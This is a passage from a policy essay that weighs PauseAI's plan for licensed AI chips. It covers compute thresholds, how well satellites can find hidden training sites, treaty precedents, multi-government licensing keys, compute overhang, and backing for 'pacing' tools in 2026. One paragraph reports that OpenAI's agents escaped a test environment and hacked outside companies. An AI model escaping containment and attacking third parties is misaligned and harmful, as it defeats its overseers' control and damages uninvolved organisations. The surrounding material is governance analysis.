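Whether these gaps matter depends on how much compute a forbidden training run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the compute limits in several proposals. A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in about ten months.

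| H100s at the site | Power | Compute in ten months | Ban at this level | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Very low: fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | White paper's example ceiling | Low: resembles ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | None of these proposals | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | High: difficult to hide |

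Satellites may well miss sites that could break a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. A site with 1,000 undeclared H100s could exceed that limit in under a year, and ten such sites could do so in about a month using distributed training.

A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce. Miotti and colleagues would also cap any one cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to about 10,000 H100s at peak speed. A hidden cluster of that size would take roughly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, so the ban by itself would not have stopped any known model. Both 10²⁷ proposals also require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that requirement would be as hard to enforce at hidden sites as a ban at 10²⁵.

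Scher and colleagues rely less on satellites to enforce their low limit. They would move chips into monitored facilities and watch any group larger than 16 H100s. This would work for chips that owners declare, but the container in the table's first row could still go unnoticed.

As training methods improve, the limit has to fall to keep preventing the same capabilities. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and new methods make training ten times as efficient, a developer will need only 10²⁵. The smallest site that could train the model in ten months then shrinks from 10,000 H100s, which satellites can probably find, to 1,000, which they may miss.

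The speed of this progress determines how long enforcement stays practical. The tenfold drop in required compute would take a little over two years if the requirement halved every eight months, and between six and seven years if it halved every two years. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so a site drawing less than 10 MW will be able to do what 10,000 H100s do now.

PauseAI illustrates the progress with ALBERT, a language model that had one-eighteenth as many parameters as the earlier model BERT but outperformed it. This is a weak example for a compute limit, because a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily take less computation to train.

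PauseAI suggests governments might regulate dangerous AI software as well as chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten say research bans might slow the fall in required compute. Neither works out how such a ban would work in practice. PauseAI concedes that software is harder to control than hardware because people can easily copy and share it. A government can count the chips leaving a factory, but it has no comparable way to stop a better training method from spreading.

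## Who would control the switch, and whether states would agree

PauseAI's fourth premise is that states may come to need a pause, and agree on one, at short notice. Critics reply that rivals would cheat, or that a pause would end in a dangerous jump in AI capability. Someone who accepts these objections to pausing could still want the tools ready in case the objections prove wrong. The off-switch raises a separate problem, because a body that could stop the world's AI chips would attract hackers and could threaten the countries that rely on it, even if it never ordered a pause.

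### Why a state might cheat

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. PauseAI describes countries in much the same way and concludes that they need a treaty. But the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a treaty was highly unlikely, because a state could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret.

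The Pause Button's effect on states' willingness to agree depends on what their leaders believe. If leaders think a superintelligent system would escape everyone's control, they have no reason to build it first. They need only assurance that their rivals have stopped, which chip tracking and inspections could help provide.

Leaders who expect to control the AI system have a motive to cheat on a pause. If they had a one-in-two chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least twice as large as the gain to deter them. A government that expected lasting military supremacy might not fear any penalty. Belrose doubted that anyone could persuade every government that AI is as hard to control as the pessimists think.

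PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes punishing uncooperative states with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, possibly military intervention. PauseAI adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the chip supply tightly enough to keep chips from them. But China makes its own AI chips, and a threat of force against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe.

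Al Ramiah and colleagues propose punishing violators by cutting off their access to chipmaking machines, design software and firmware updates. The United States and its allies supply most of these, so the penalty would work best against smaller importers and worst against the United States.

### What the treaty precedents support

Al Ramiah and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, as their main precedent. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and they gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through inspections, cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material. It uncovered Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s.

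North Korea shows the limits of this system. Inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in the 1990s, but the response did not stop it from announcing its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and building a bomb. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this failure but still consider the treaty the most successful model available.

The treaty also places the fewest limits on the strongest states. It recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and requires the others to forgo nuclear weapons, which most had not built. A pause would place the most limits on the United States and China, which lead in AI. The number of countries that signed the nuclear treaty is therefore weak evidence about whether those two would accept a pause.

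The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because it bans the same weapons for all 193 members, which have destroyed virtually all their declared stockpiles. A member that suspects another can request a surprise inspection, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a similar right for data centres. They concede that enforcement is difficult against powerful or uncooperative states and in war zones.

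Belrose objected that chemical weapons are a poor comparison because advanced AI would be far more useful to both armies and civilians. Al Ramiah and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ingredients with ordinary industrial uses, which regulators have controlled without banning. A pause could likewise leave smaller AI systems alone, but governments would still have to give up the systems with the greatest military promise.

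The Wassenaar Arrangement requires much less of its members. The 42 members share lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, and each applies its own export controls. The arrangement has no inspectors, decides by consensus and does not include China. Al Ramiah and colleagues see it as a way to begin cooperating on chips before governments are ready for a binding treaty, though they cite scholars who argue that it has had no noticeable effect on weapon sales.

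AI chips are also harder to police than fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Ansari points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but have no comparable way to detect a chip. Factories make millions of chips a year for many civilian uses. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. But chips and fissile material both depend on a few specialised suppliers, which makes both easier to police.

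None of these treaties is a precedent for acting at short notice. Ansari notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed as an example of fast action. This US programme helped produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year instead of the usual five to ten. They admit that it was a national effort towards something almost everyone wanted. The programme is better evidence that a government can build tools quickly than that rival states can agree to use them.

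### A switch in someone else's hands

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia argues that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure for hackers to attack. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The company compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device designed to give the US government access to its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it.

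The comparison only partly fits offline licensing. The Clipper Chip was designed to let officials read private messages, whereas a licence need not reveal any data. Owners would know about the licensing system, so it would not be a secret backdoor. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is stronger. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences during a pause, and an attacker who stopped the authority from issuing licences could shut down chips that nobody meant to pause.

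Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise the danger of forged licences and call for secure key management. They also want the hardware designs published so that every country can check them. Neither they nor PauseAI explains how ordinary users would keep working if the licensing body failed.

Foreign governments also worry that whoever holds the key could use it against them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. A report in the state-run China Daily (2025) linked the regulator's concern to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Beijing may have had commercial motives too, but a mere proposal to track chips was enough to provoke a dispute.

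The white paper would do little to reassure China. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the authority could refuse to renew a licence if a chip "falls under new export control regimes", so a system built for a shared safety agreement could enforce one country's trade policy. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates the power to disable chips, whatever its technical merits.

One proposed solution is to make several governments sign each licence. Petrie and colleagues, who designed the flexHEG, suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen group. The choice of rule decides who can coerce whom:

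- If five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures, any three can keep the chips running, and any three can stop them by refusing to sign.
- If a licence needs all five signatures, one government can stop every chip.
- If only the United States and China hold keys, requiring both signatures lets either shut down the other's data centres. Requiring just one lets each country license itself, so neither is restrained.

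A narrower version would require joint approval only for large training runs, so a refusal would block a run without shutting down a hospital's computers. But the chips would have to detect large runs, which a simple licence meter cannot do.

Ansari gives joint control the lowest readiness rating, *speculative*. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who should hold the keys. It is also unclear what should happen when a government fails to respond. If silence counts as refusal, a political crisis in one capital could stop chips everywhere.

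PauseAI's plan leaves the keys with a single authority. Al Ramiah and colleagues also put a central authority in charge of licensing, either a national regulator or a treaty body. They suggest joint approval only for unlocking finished models.

The chip tracking that the United States is developing for export control could make a shared system easier to build but harder to agree on. It would give chipmakers experience in identifying and locating chips. But China would not accept a shared system that, like the Chip Security Act, left out American data centres. Ansari also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry. To make this tracking a shared system, the United States would have to accept the same checks at home and let other countries see the results. Ansari recommends that governments start agreeing on common standards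 for chip registries now.

### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose's best-known objection is that a pause could create a compute overhang. During a pause, companies could keep buying chips, and chips would keep improving, but nobody could use them for a large training run. When the pause ended, developers could use all that computing power at once. Capability might then jump suddenly, with no intermediate models for researchers to learn from.

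Belrose assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which would mean 16-fold growth in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Over a three-year pause it would grow only about 2.3-fold, but better training methods could add to that. Over those three years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.8 if it halved every two years, or about 23 if it halved every eight months. Together, hardware and methods would make each dollar go between 6 and 52 times as far.

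Much of this progress would happen without a pause, but a pause adds the danger that the effects of that progress would arrive together. A ban on large experiments might slow the search for better methods, so the higher figure is probably too high for a real pause.

PauseAI says it would also restrict relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, and in its policy proposal it suggests limiting advances in chip design and lithography. Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap chip production, with governments dividing a quota among manufacturers. Their models are American quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC, the oil producers' group. The quota would have to limit total computing power, because manufacturers could get around a limit on the number of chips by making each one faster.

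The Pause Button could also help end a pause gradually. A regulator could raise the limit on training in small steps and stop raising it if a new model proved dangerous. Belrose accepted that a slow release would reduce the overhang, but expected politics to make the release rushed or haphazard.

Belrose also warned that a pause would hold back alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. That objection has weakened since 2023, because if a pause left existing models in use, researchers could study systems trained with far more compute than GPT-4. PauseAI would also permit larger training runs if developers could ensure their safety.

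A pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett doubts that developers could prove their systems safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. PauseAI replies that it would ban only the largest general models and state in advance when development could resume. But it would lift the ban only once developers can build provably safe AI, and it accepts in its policy proposal that this may never happen, in which case it would keep the ban permanently.

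A permanent ban would need an institution to enforce it indefinitely. Belrose feared that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of worldwide tyranny, and would have opposed a pause on that ground alone. The objection applies to building the switch as well as to using it. PauseAI says it does not propose putting all advanced AI development in one organisation, and it wants any superintelligent system to be under democratic control, but it does not explain who would restrain the enforcement agency.

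### Who supports the tools in 2026

In 2023, David Manheim raised a more practical objection, that proposals for a pause had no clear criteria, no support from the governments and companies that would have to take part, and no workable means of monitoring or enforcement. Manheim still wanted governments to start building the capacity to stop dangerous AI.

PauseAI's plan partly meets the demand for criteria. The white paper proposes a compute threshold but does not settle on a figure, and nobody has defined the proof of safety that would end a pause. The plan provides detailed designs for enforcement, where there had been almost nothing before. Hidden chips remain a serious gap, however, and the plan does not supply the missing political support.

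On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. This gives some support to PauseAI's expectation that such events will create an opening for an international pause. However, the incident only stopped work at one company for a time, and it did not lead states to agree on a pause.

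A week later, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI to build better AI. Nolan (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

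The signatories share PauseAI's central idea that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for preparation, not a change of pace now. PauseAI wants to use the tools immediately. The signatories also don't mention chips or a compute threshold in their request, so it is not an endorsement of PauseAI's mechanisms.

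In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree among themselves on a way to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement could be quicker to reach than a treaty, but it would not bind a company that stayed out.

Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

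Amodei and PauseAI both want governments to have the power to stop a training run. But Amodei opposes a general pause and wants officials to judge the risks of particular models. His plan applies to companies that the government can identify and inspect. PauseAI also wants to stop runs at undeclared sites and in countries that refuse inspections.

The proposal closest to PauseAI's is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. It would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its treaty. Nuclear arms control offers some support for starting small, since Washington and Moscow made their own agreements before the wider treaty. The draft agreement would gather chips in monitored facilities and also prohibit some AI research. It depends more on access to buildings than on a master key, so it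 could avoid some of the coercion problem, but both governments would have to admit inspectors to their most valuable data centres.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | Who would decide | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's web page | Creation of superintelligent AI | A single licensing authority, under an international agreement | Licensed chips |
| White paper | Training above a compute threshold | National regulators and an international body | Licences, tracking and production quotas |
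| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Monitored facilities |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI development | Not specified | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei's plan | Training judged too risky | Government | Testing and evaluators inside companies |
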